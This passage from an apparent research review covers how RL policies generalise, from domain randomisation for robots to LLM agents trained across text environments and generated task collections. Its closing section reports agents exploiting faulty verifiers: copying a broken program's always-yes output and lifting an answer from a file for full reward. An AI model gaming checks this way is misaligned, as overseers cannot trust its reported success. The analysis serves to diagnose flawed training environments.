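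The program estimated the pendulum's mass and length by applying random forces for 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 runs and finding the values that best explained the noisy readings. It then trained a policy either at this estimate or over a range of up to 50% either side of it. Rizvi and Tomar trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations of run count and range, and tested them on the hidden pendulum. Scores were negative, and higher scores were better.

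With no measurement, the average scores were between −717 and −771, whatever the width of the range. When the policy trained only at the estimate, five measurement runs raised the score to about −420, and ten raised it to −344. Forty more runs added only 7 points. After any measurement, widening the range never raised the score, and the widest range lowered it by 165 to 198 points.

Randomising around the starting guess without measurement unsurprisingly failed, because the range never reached the true mass. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also trained policies on every mass and length between 0.3 and 3.0, which included the true values. These policies scored −749, no better than policies trained at the wrong guess. Including the real system in the range was not enough, because a single policy had to control both very light and very heavy pendulums, and it did poorly on the real one.

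This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' bounds, which apply to the best possible policy with memory. Rizvi and Tomar used a standard learning algorithm and didn't describe any memory. They also trained every policy for only 75,000 steps, which may have been too few for the widest ranges. A policy that could identify the pendulum from its first few swings might have lost much less performance.

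The measurements didn't have to be exact. Most of the loss had gone after 50 runs, even though the estimate was still off by 0.64 on average, compared with 1.12 for the starting guess. But the test strongly favoured measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator used the same equations as the pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to help more when the equations are wrong. They cite earlier work in which pushing a simulated robot with random forces did about as well as adapting the policy during use. Even in their test, randomising over a wide range helped when there was no measurement and the starting guess was very far off.

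OpenAI's robot hand did best with the widest randomisation ranges, but its policy had memory and had to handle contact and wear that the simulator reproduced badly. The cart-pole and the pendulum had simpler physics that their simulators described well, and they did best with narrow ranges or no randomisation. It therefore makes sense to measure what the simulator can represent and randomise what remains uncertain.

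Chen and colleagues' bound for infinitely many worlds shows how a randomisation range can be too narrow or too wide. The bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world. If the range leaves out the real value, that probability may be zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Doubling the width of a range that already includes the real value roughly halves the probability, so this part of the bound doubles. Doubling ten ranges at once multiplies it by 1,024. The actual loss may grow far less than the bound, but if engineers widen every range to be safe, the policy will practise much less often on anything like the real robot.

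### Fitting the range to real data

Another approach is to adjust the ranges until policies trained on them do well on the target. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, tried this with two simulated walking robots, training them in one physics simulator and testing them in another. They started from a default distribution for masses, damping and gravity, and repeatedly changed it according to the test scores. The final distributions raised those scores by an average of 102% for one robot and 80% for the other. The improvement varied widely, but was at least 19% in all five repeats for each robot. On a physical robot this method would be slow and possibly dangerous, since every candidate distribution needs a newly trained policy and a real test.

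Recordings of the robot are safer to use, because the robot doesn't have to try out any half-trained policies. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that chooses the distribution p of simulator settings that best explains the recordings:

maximise over p: Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action the robot took, and s′ is what happened next. P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with settings ξ assigns to that result, E averages this probability over settings drawn from p, and the sum runs over all the recordings. A distribution scores well if its simulators would often have produced the results recorded on the robot.

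Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with more recordings, the best distribution concentrates on the robot's true settings. The proof requires that the simulator respond continuously to changes in its settings and that every recorded event be possible in it. The recordings must also contain enough information to distinguish the true settings from all others. For example, recordings of a stationary cart cannot reveal its mass, however many there are. Without that information, the method ends up with one or more of the settings that explain the recordings equally well, and some of those may be wrong in situations the robot has not yet met.

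A well-fitted distribution also reduces the factor M in Chen and colleagues' argument. With 100 equally likely worlds, the gap could be as large as 100 × C. If half the draws match the real world, the gap is at most 2 × C by the same argument.

The proof also assumes that some choice of settings reproduces the real robot exactly. Fickinger and colleagues show that when none does, the method still settles on the settings that best fit the recordings. If the simulator leaves out the slack in the robot's gears, for example, the method might compensate with extra friction. A policy trained with that friction could do well on movements like those in the recordings and badly on others. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

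### More scenes or more objects

Ranges of mass and friction matter less for a robot that has to pick up many different things in people's homes. Its designer has to decide which rooms and objects to simulate. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of variety. All of its tests took place in simulation, so they show how well training carries over to new simulated scenes and objects, but not to a physical robot.

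The researchers started with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Before further training, it succeeded in about 30% of the simulated tasks. In one set of experiments, they trained it to pick up a box in 1, 4, 8 or 16 scenes. In another, they trained it with 1, 4 or 8 different objects, each in a single scene. They tested it on the box in eight new scenes and on eight new objects, and repeated each experiment three times.

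They used several training methods. In the simplest, the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts. In another, the model did not change, but a second network learned to score possible movements, and at each step the robot made the highest-scoring of 32 suggested movements.

Training in more scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 percentage points with imitation and 36.5 with scoring. But with both methods, success on new objects fell below its level before the extra training, which was about 30%. With scoring, it partly recovered as the number of scenes grew.

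With scoring, results on new objects were below the starting level after practice with one or four objects, but above it after practice with eight. When the number of tasks was held at eight, practising with different scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage in new scenes, and practising with different objects gave a 9.4-point advantage on new objects.

A new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, whereas a new object often needs a different grip. A robot trained in sixteen kitchens can learn to find a box against a new background without learning how to hold a fork. Tobin and colleagues found much the same with their simulated tables, where each kind of variation mainly prevented the corresponding kind of error.

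A larger experiment in the same study varied scenes and objects together, with up to 144 tasks. Its best method trained the model itself to favour movements that the second network scored highly. This raised the success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 on new objects. The improvement on new objects depended on how closely they resembled the ones in training. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with knives and forks, which need a similar grip. With wine bottles, the method did much worse than the original model, succeeding only 12% of the time even after practice on all 144 tasks.

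Korniak and colleagues repeated part of the study on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that often differ in goals and movements as well as objects. Training on as many as 64 of these tasks did not improve performance on new ones, and the imitation method made it substantially worse.

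## Language-model agents trained in one environment and tested in another

Researchers can put a language-model agent into any environment with a text interface, so they can train it in one and test it in another with different tasks, actions and rules. They could not do this with an agent built to play CoinRun.

### How a language model learns from an environment

At each step, the model reads a description of the task and the current situation, such as a page of search results. It then writes some reasoning and an action, such as "open fridge". At the end of the episode, the verifier often gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

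Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, to learn from these rewards:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight. The attempts differ because the model samples its words at random.
2. The verifier gives each attempt i a score, rᵢ.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.
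4. The program changes the model's weights so that the words in attempts with a positive A become more probable and the words in attempts with a negative A become less probable.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an A of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same A, so a useless step in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, the model learns nothing from that task. Training can therefore stall in an environment where the model almost never succeeds.

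Unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned the game from scratch, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text. That text includes rough information about how online shops work and where people keep knives. The model can often do some of the tasks in an environment before training there, so training in one environment can lower its score in another as well as raise it.

This earlier knowledge also affects what transfers. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer from training on mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from. Transfer was minimal in areas such as abstract logic, which are rarer in that text.

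The studies in this section share a small set of environments:

| Environment | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with the help of a search engine |
| TextCraft | Makes items from ingredients, as in the game Minecraft |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores described in text, such as putting two knives in a drawer |
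| BabyAI | Moves around a simple grid world and handles objects and doors |
| ScienceWorld | Does laboratory tasks, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target in a small grid without getting it stuck |

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in the first five of these environments. They classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100 on hard tasks it had not trained on, averaged over eight attempts at each.

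| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The agents also needed fewer steps. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.2 steps per task, down from 10.8.

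Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first, then hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of their ten comparisons, so the evidence for it is mixed. In WebShop, for example, the 7B model did better when trained on easy and hard tasks together.

An agent that moves from easy to hard tasks within an environment still uses the same actions and gets the same style of feedback.

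### Moving to a new environment

Agents transferred much less of their skill to other environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five, with these results:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
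| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by 41 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model's average gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Both averages for unfamiliar environments include some losses. When tested in a different environment from the one it trained in, the 7B model improved in 15 of the 20 combinations and got worse in five.

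The largest gain came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop, both of which require searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and then picked an unsuitable item. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

The largest loss occurred when the agent trained in BabyAI was tested in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions, and so chose invalid actions in environments that don't provide them. But after the same BabyAI training, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on action lists alone doesn't explain why BabyAI training lowered one model's WebShop score and raised the other's.

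The test environment mattered too. Almost any training helped in TextCraft and BabyAI, which Xi and colleagues attribute to how little background knowledge those environments require. Transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was harder, which the team attributes to strict checking of actions and limited feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, without indicating what to change. This explanation is incomplete, since the team classifies TextCraft as equally strict, with equally sparse rewards.

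### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Some pairs gave very good results. The agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before the TextCraft training, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there.

Across all pairs, scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points while agents trained in the second. Scores in TextCraft fell most, by 4 to 9 points depending on which environment followed it. In the second environment, agents scored an average of 2.3 points lower than agents trained only there. The gap was much larger for the agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for the agent trained only in BabyAI.

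Training in a second environment barely improved transfer to unfamiliar ones. Averaged over the 20 pairs, agents trained in two environments scored 3.8 points above the untrained model in the three they had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points for agents trained in one. The choice of environments mattered much more than the number. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the other three by an average of 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5.

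The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues think BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to start.

The team also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. The two approaches gave similar final scores, although agents trained in sequence sometimes forgot part of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA. The team tried only a few of the possible orders. Because no environment was held out for testing, the experiment can't show whether training on a broad mixture helps an agent in an unfamiliar one.

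Two environments are far fewer than the thousands of levels CoinRun agents needed. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes extra episodes or tasks under familiar rules from environments with new rules. Large generated collections can supply environments with new rules.

### Which environments preserve other skills

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent will perform in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban and tested it in the other three, repeating each experiment three times.

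The model almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld, so reinforcement learning had too few successes there to learn from. The team therefore first trained it to imitate expert runs in ScienceWorld, mixed with some of its own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning after this warm-up. The last two columns give changes in success rate, in percentage points.

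| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell, whereas Xi and colleagues had found small gains on average. The two teams used different models, and the models' starting points may also have mattered. The Qwen models had not been trained in these environments before, so any training could teach them general skills such as writing an action in a valid form. The Llama model had already learned some of this during its warm-up.

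Liu, Guan and colleagues propose that two properties of a training environment protect an agent's other skills. The first is how much state information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured as the average number of characters in the state description. The second is planning complexity, which they measured as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50. ScienceWorld and Sokoban have high planning complexity and fairly rich states. WebShop has long pages but needs less planning, and ALFWorld has short descriptions.

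Realism didn't explain the results. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve walking between rooms and handling objects, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Yet training in ALFWorld lowered the model's success rate in ScienceWorld from 18% to 10%, while training in Sokoban, which "transferred well" only by comparison, lowered it to 13%.

The team acknowledges that the evidence for the two properties is thin. Four environments are too few to separate the effects of these properties from those of other differences between the environments. The measure of planning complexity also depends heavily on how often the model fails, because failed attempts count as 50 steps. Ranking the four environments by the warmed-up model's failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by step count.

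Another possibility is that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in training, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. To check this, the team trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, which raised its gain to 68 points, above the ALFWorld agent's 61. The Sokoban agent still ranked higher overall, but its success rate in ScienceWorld fell to 9.7%, about the same as after ALFWorld training, so its advantage in the team's main example disappeared.

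### Adding irrelevant text

Liu, Guan and colleagues then made the states richer by adding text that had nothing to do with the task, such as a mention of a greasy spoon near the sink in ALFWorld or invented advertisements in WebShop. They added this text in half of the training attempts and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged.

For the warmed-up model, the added text raised the average success rate in unfamiliar environments by 4.4 points after WebShop training, and by a little over 1 point after ALFWorld or Sokoban training. These gains were 33%, 7% and 6% of the original scores. Only one of the nine scores was higher than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mostly reduced the decline caused by that training.

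The team also tried this on a model that had skipped the imitation stage and had only a little reinforcement learning in WebShop. After training in Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the added text and to 24.8% with it. But the added text lowered its success rate in Sokoban by 2 to 3 points after training in either of the other environments.

Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better transfer. Their experiment supports adding text more clearly than it supports this explanation, because the added text was random and so made training more varied as well as longer to read. Tobin and colleagues similarly trained vision networks with random distractor objects, and the networks learned to ignore clutter on a real table.

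Letting the model reason in words before each action often had a larger effect. When the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld without written reasoning, it succeeded in WebShop only 1% of the time, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. Reasoning mattered less in the training environment, where the model that skipped the imitation stage reached 77% without reasoning and 73% with it. An agent trained without reasoning can apparently learn shortcuts that work only in its training environment.

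### Changing what the agent practises

Designers can also change the tasks without building a new environment. In *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program explored ScienceWorld and ALFWorld by choosing random actions and recorded the situations it reached. Each recorded situation became a goal for the agent to reach from the same starting point. The verifier only had to check whether the description of the agent's situation matched the recorded one, so nobody had to write the tasks.

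Agents that practised this way in ScienceWorld did better in ALFWorld than agents trained on ScienceWorld's human-written tasks. Using the method before ordinary training also raised the final success rate of the small Qwen3-4B model from 86% to 92% in ALFWorld, and from 50% to 56% in ScienceWorld. These agents had more training in total, which may explain part of the improvement.

Learning to predict what an environment will do may transfer better than learning to act in it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts an environment's response to each action. Training on the command line alone raised its prediction score there by 14.2 points, and also raised its scores for software engineering by 11.5 points, web search by 11.8 and a standard way of calling tools by 5.0. The improvement began within ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning how to present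 its predictions. None of these scores measures whether the model could do the tasks itself.

### The same training on two models

The model also affects what transfers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using the same algorithm for 200 training steps. Each problem was a single question with a checkable answer, so the models didn't have to take a series of actions. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

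| Test | Qwen3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The models came from different makers, and Gemma-3 had already been trained to follow instructions, while this version of Qwen3 had not. Even so, the training made Qwen3 worse at using tools and better at planning, and neither change occurred in Gemma-3, so a designer who had tested only Qwen3 would have wrongly predicted both results for Gemma-3.

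Cheng and colleagues attribute such results to a change in which strategies a model prefers. They sampled 16 answers from Qwen3 to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model's 16 answers used three strategies before training and only one after.

In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that work best across similar training problems and drops the rest. Among those it keeps, the model's original preferences stay in proportion. If a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, then

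success after training = P(kept and valid) / P(kept)

where P is the probability that the untrained model picks a strategy of that kind on the new task. For example, suppose that training keeps strategies A and B, while the new task needs B or C:

| Strategy | Kept by training? | Works on the new task? | First model's preference | Second model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 50% | 10% |
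| B | Yes | Yes | 30% | 50% |
| C | No | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| D | No | No | 0% | 40% |

Both models succeed half the time before training. Afterwards, the first succeeds 37.5% of the time (30/80) and the second 83% (50/60). The same training therefore harms one model and helps the other. This fits the results for Qwen3 and Gemma-3 but doesn't prove what caused them, because the team compared strategies before and after training only for Qwen3.

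### Missing skill, unfamiliar interface or forgetting

When an agent fails in a new environment, it may never have had the necessary skill. It may have the skill but be unable to use it with unfamiliar commands or feedback. Or it may have forgotten during training how to do a task it could do before. These causes can't be told apart from a single score, and each needs a different remedy.

Forgetting is the easiest to check for, because researchers can also test the original model. *TSRL* (2026) defines it as performance on earlier tasks after training minus performance before. By this measure, the 7B model trained in BabyAI lost 18 points on WebShop. But the model may still know how to do the WebShop tasks. If it had only come to rely on lists of actions, providing such lists in WebShop should restore much of its score.

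Imitation usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma-3 to imitate 40,000 worked math solutions, its tool-use score fell from 43.3 to 9.3, whereas reinforcement learning had raised it. According to *TSRL*, reinforcement learning may not fully restore abilities lost in an earlier imitation stage.

Imitation can also protect skills that its examples cover. After Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the warmed-up Llama model in Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. Without the imitation stage, it fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The warm-up examples did not include Sokoban, and when the team trained the warmed-up model in WebShop, its Sokoban success rate fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the model without the imitation stage held steady. The warm-up examples included the model's own WebShop and ALFWorld attempts, which the team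 did not check for success, so the examples did not have to be good ones to protect a skill.

A missing skill is a more likely explanation when the agent did badly both before and after training. In a SearchQA example from Xi and colleagues, an agent trained there failed at first, then made its searches more specific and found the answer. An agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search. It could operate the search engine but hadn't learned to refine a query, so it needed practice at searching, and clearer commands wouldn't have helped.

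Researchers test how an agent handles an unfamiliar interface by changing how it gives commands while keeping the task the same. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments but kept the descriptions of what each action did. AgentLM-14B, which had been trained to imitate successful runs, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with names of similar meaning and 3.1 with meaningless names. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, did slightly better with the new names than with the old. Most of AgentLM's WebShop performance therefore depended on the names it had practised with. However, GPT-5 mini also lacked this training, and its score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with the meaningless names.

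Recent models also struggle with larger changes to the interface. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways, for example by merging several tools into one or splitting one command into several calls. A program translated every version back into the same underlying actions, so the tasks never changed. Across 11 models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the version. Merging all the tools for a kind of task into one lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points, while splitting them mostly did little harm.

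Reinforcement learning on a mixture of versions with these changes made a small Qwen model more reliable on those versions without lowering its score on the original tools. The improvement carried over to new combinations of the changes it had practised, but not to new kinds of change. Imitation learning on the same mixture improved performance on the practised versions but worsened it on others.

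*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports broader success with an extra training signal that penalises the model for choosing different actions when given the same task through two equivalent interfaces. This improved accuracy on interface changes absent from training. It made the choice of tool more consistent but barely reduced errors in the tool's arguments. Such errors accounted for about half of the failed calls in Turing's calendar test.

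An agent can also learn an unfamiliar interface while using it, much as OpenAI's robot hand adjusted to a new cube. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a grid game whose four movement commands were called A, B, C and D. The commands' meanings changed with each new environment but stayed the same across the tasks within it. After each task, the model could write itself a note to read before the next, and training rewarded it for notes that led to success on later tasks.

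On the first task in a new environment, training raised the success rate only from 18% to 45%, because the model had no advance information about which direction each command moved it. On the fourth task, when the model could read its own notes, training raised the success rate from 28% to 76%.

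## Generated environments for language models: number against quality

Xi and colleagues trained agents in at most five environments, all designed by people. Developers now use programs, often language models, to write thousands of environments. They disagree about whether to generate more or improve the ones they have, and they don't all count them the same way.

### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

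Suppose an agent works in a simulated music-streaming service, and a user asks it for a playlist of one artist's most popular tracks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* distinguishes three ways to give this agent more practice:

- Trajectory scaling adds attempts. The agent makes the same playlist again and again.
- Task scaling adds requests within the same service, such as deleting a playlist or finding an artist's oldest album. The tools still work in the same way.
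- Environment scaling adds services with different rules. In one, a search returns only ten tracks at a time. In another, a playlist stays hidden until its owner approves it.

An agent that has practised on many requests in the original service may still treat the ten tracks as the complete list, because every search there returned all the results.

New rules count only if the agent could notice them. Rewriting the service's database in another programming language changes nothing that the agent sees. To compare environments E and E′, the paper uses

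d(E, E′) = largest difference, over test policies π, between P(record | π, E) and P(record | π, E′)

where a record lists what the agent observed, what it did and what feedback it got. If d is zero, the two programs are the same environment as far as those policies can tell. The paper calls for more sets of rules, but it is a position paper and makes its case by argument.

### Building an environment and checking it

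A generated environment needs a state, tools, a task and a verifier. The streaming service comes from AgentWorldModel, a set of 1,000 synthetic environments that Amazon researchers used to train a model called Rufus-Air. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes each environment's state as a database that the agent reads and changes through about 35 tools. The task is the user's request. The verifier is code that inspects the database after the agent has finished, so an agent that only reports having made the playlist gets no reward.

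*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming problems into environments. One problem is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. A language model splits the known solution into tools and hides the list from the agent, which can ask for the target and the list's length, look up one position at a time, and submit an answer. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, the agent might look up a few positions and submit 9, for a reward of 1.

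The language model makes mistakes when it writes these environments, so Du and colleagues check each one:

1. Generate test inputs, including unusual cases, and run the original solution on them to get the right answers.
2. Ask a language model for ten programs that solve the task using only the environment's tools.
3. Keep the environment if at least one of the ten passes every test within the time and memory limits.
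4. Drop any environment with fewer than four tools, and any version of a task that takes fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls.
5. Let Qwen2.5-32B try each remaining version four times, and keep those it solves at most once.

The five-number list would fail the fourth step because it takes too few calls. About 13,000 environments and 80,000 versions of their tasks remained.

The third step shows that an agent can solve the task, but not that the verifier rejects wrong answers. The risk of accepting a wrong answer is small in CodeGym, where the verifier compares a submitted answer with a known one, but larger when an agent has to repair a server or write a program.

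### Evidence that variety helps

After training in CodeGym, Qwen2.5-32B scored 8.7 points higher on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. Chang and colleagues report similar gains from AgentWorldModel. They removed tasks that looked impossible and tasks that their model always or never solved, leaving about 2,000 of 10,000. Training on these raised the model's score from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on Tau2-Retail, in which the agent serves simulated shoppers. Its scores in maths, science, programming and following instructions rose slightly.

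These before-and-after figures don't show whether varied environments helped more than practice alone, because Chang and colleagues did not train a second model on 2,000 tasks from a single environment. Practising tool calls in any one environment might have helped as much. Rufus-Air's earlier imitation stage also used a public dataset, AReaL-tau2-data. The team searched the imitation data for text from the Tau2 tests and found none, but the model was probably already familiar with the style of task.

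Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared more and less varied training directly. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 generated problems, using either one type or 5,000 problems of each of four types:

| Type | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Induction | Write a function from a description and some example inputs and outputs |
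| Deduction | Work out what a given function returns for a given input |
| Abduction | Find an input that makes a given function return a given output |
| Fuzzing | Find an input that makes a given function fail a test |

The model did better on two sets of maths problems when trained on the mixture than when trained on induction alone, although all the training was in programming. On new programming problems, the mixture gave slightly worse results with one attempt and better results with ten. Training on the mixture also gave better maths results than training on 25,000 real contest problems, for both Qwen3 and Llama3.1-8B.

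The experiment doesn't show whether the variety of problems or the particular types added made the difference. The answer to all three added types is a value instead of a program, and deduction involves working through a calculation step by step, which could be good practice for maths even without the other types. Testing this would require training on 20,000 problems of each added type alone. If the mixture still beat the best single type, variety would be the likely reason.

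Qwen3 improved about as much when trained on 25,000 real contest problems as when trained on 81,000. With the same amount of training, the 25,000 real problems plus 20,000 generated ones gave better results on most programming measures than the 81,000 real problems.

### Fewer tasks with fewer faults

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, got better results by discarding most of TMax, a collection of about 14,400 generated tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal. They call each task an environment, but the files and goals vary far more than the way commands work, so TMax is closer to task scaling.

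GPT-5.4 read the instructions, set-up files and verifier for each task, and found a fault in more than 60% of them. The most common fault, found in 40% of the collection, was a verifier that would accept work that didn't meet the task's requirements. The team dropped the faulty tasks without repairing their verifiers, and also dropped any tasks that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. Their method, RIVER, trains agents on the remaining tasks and adds a small penalty when an agent repeats nearly the same command and gets nearly the same result.

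RIVER used under 30% of TMax's tasks but improved models of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters more than the full collection did. Its average gains were 106% larger on one terminal test and 30% larger on another. However, the scores for the full collection came from its developers' report, and the two teams used somewhat different set-ups.

Yao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter model and the same number of tasks. The model averaged 12.5 on four terminal tests before reinforcement learning, 17.7 after training on 3,500 random TMax tasks, and 19.4 after RIVER. Unfiltered tasks, most of them probably faulty, therefore produced three-quarters of the improvement. The last 1.7 points may partly come from the repetition penalty, and scores varied by about a point between repeats.

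The filtered tasks probably still include many bad ones. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed a sample of 120 tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings. It found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had marked faulty, but also in 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had marked clean.

The team then varied how many subject areas the training tasks covered, and tested the models on about 300 other tasks from the filtered collection:

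| Areas in training | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 32.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% |
| 4 | 53.6% |
| 6 | 55.2% |
| 8 | 53.9% |

Training on about 800 tasks in debugging and system administration gave almost 80% of the improvement from training on all eight areas. It also raised the success rate on numerical tasks, which were not in the training, from 45.5% to 57.6%. Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches habits useful in any area, such as inspecting files before changing them, and that the model has already learned the individual commands.

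Their evidence for this is mostly correlational. An agent's habits predicted its success better than the skills it used did. But when the team rewarded agents for checking their work before finishing, the agents checked more often and did no better. The test tasks also used the same generator and terminal as the training tasks, so the experiment can't show how many areas an agent must train in before it can handle different rules.

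### How a faulty verifier teaches an error

One TMax task supplies a program that should decide whether a software version meets a requirement, such as "at least 1.0.0". The agent must write a replacement, and the verifier checks whether the two programs give the same outputs. But the supplied program is broken. It returned yes for every input the agent tried, including version 0.9.0 with the requirement "at least 1.0.0".

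Suppose a model attempts this task eight times. Six attempts produce programs that compare versions properly, so they disagree with the broken program and get a reward of 0. The other two produce programs that always answer yes, and get a reward of 1. Under GRPO, the advantage, A, is then about 1.73 for each of these two attempts and about −0.58 for each of the six that compare properly.

Training therefore makes the useless program more likely and the correct one less likely. It also reinforces the steps that led to the useless program, such as probing the supplied program for a pattern to copy. An agent in Yao and colleagues' study did this after remarking that the program appeared to have a bug. In another task, an agent had to read scrolling text from a video and came across a file containing the right answer. It still tried to read the video, but when the result was poor, it copied the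 answer from the file for full reward.

Other verifiers reject correct work. One task required the agent to make a web server listen at a particular address and port, but the verifier accepted only a setting that gave the port alone. An agent that followed the instruction failed, though it could have passed by leaving out the address.

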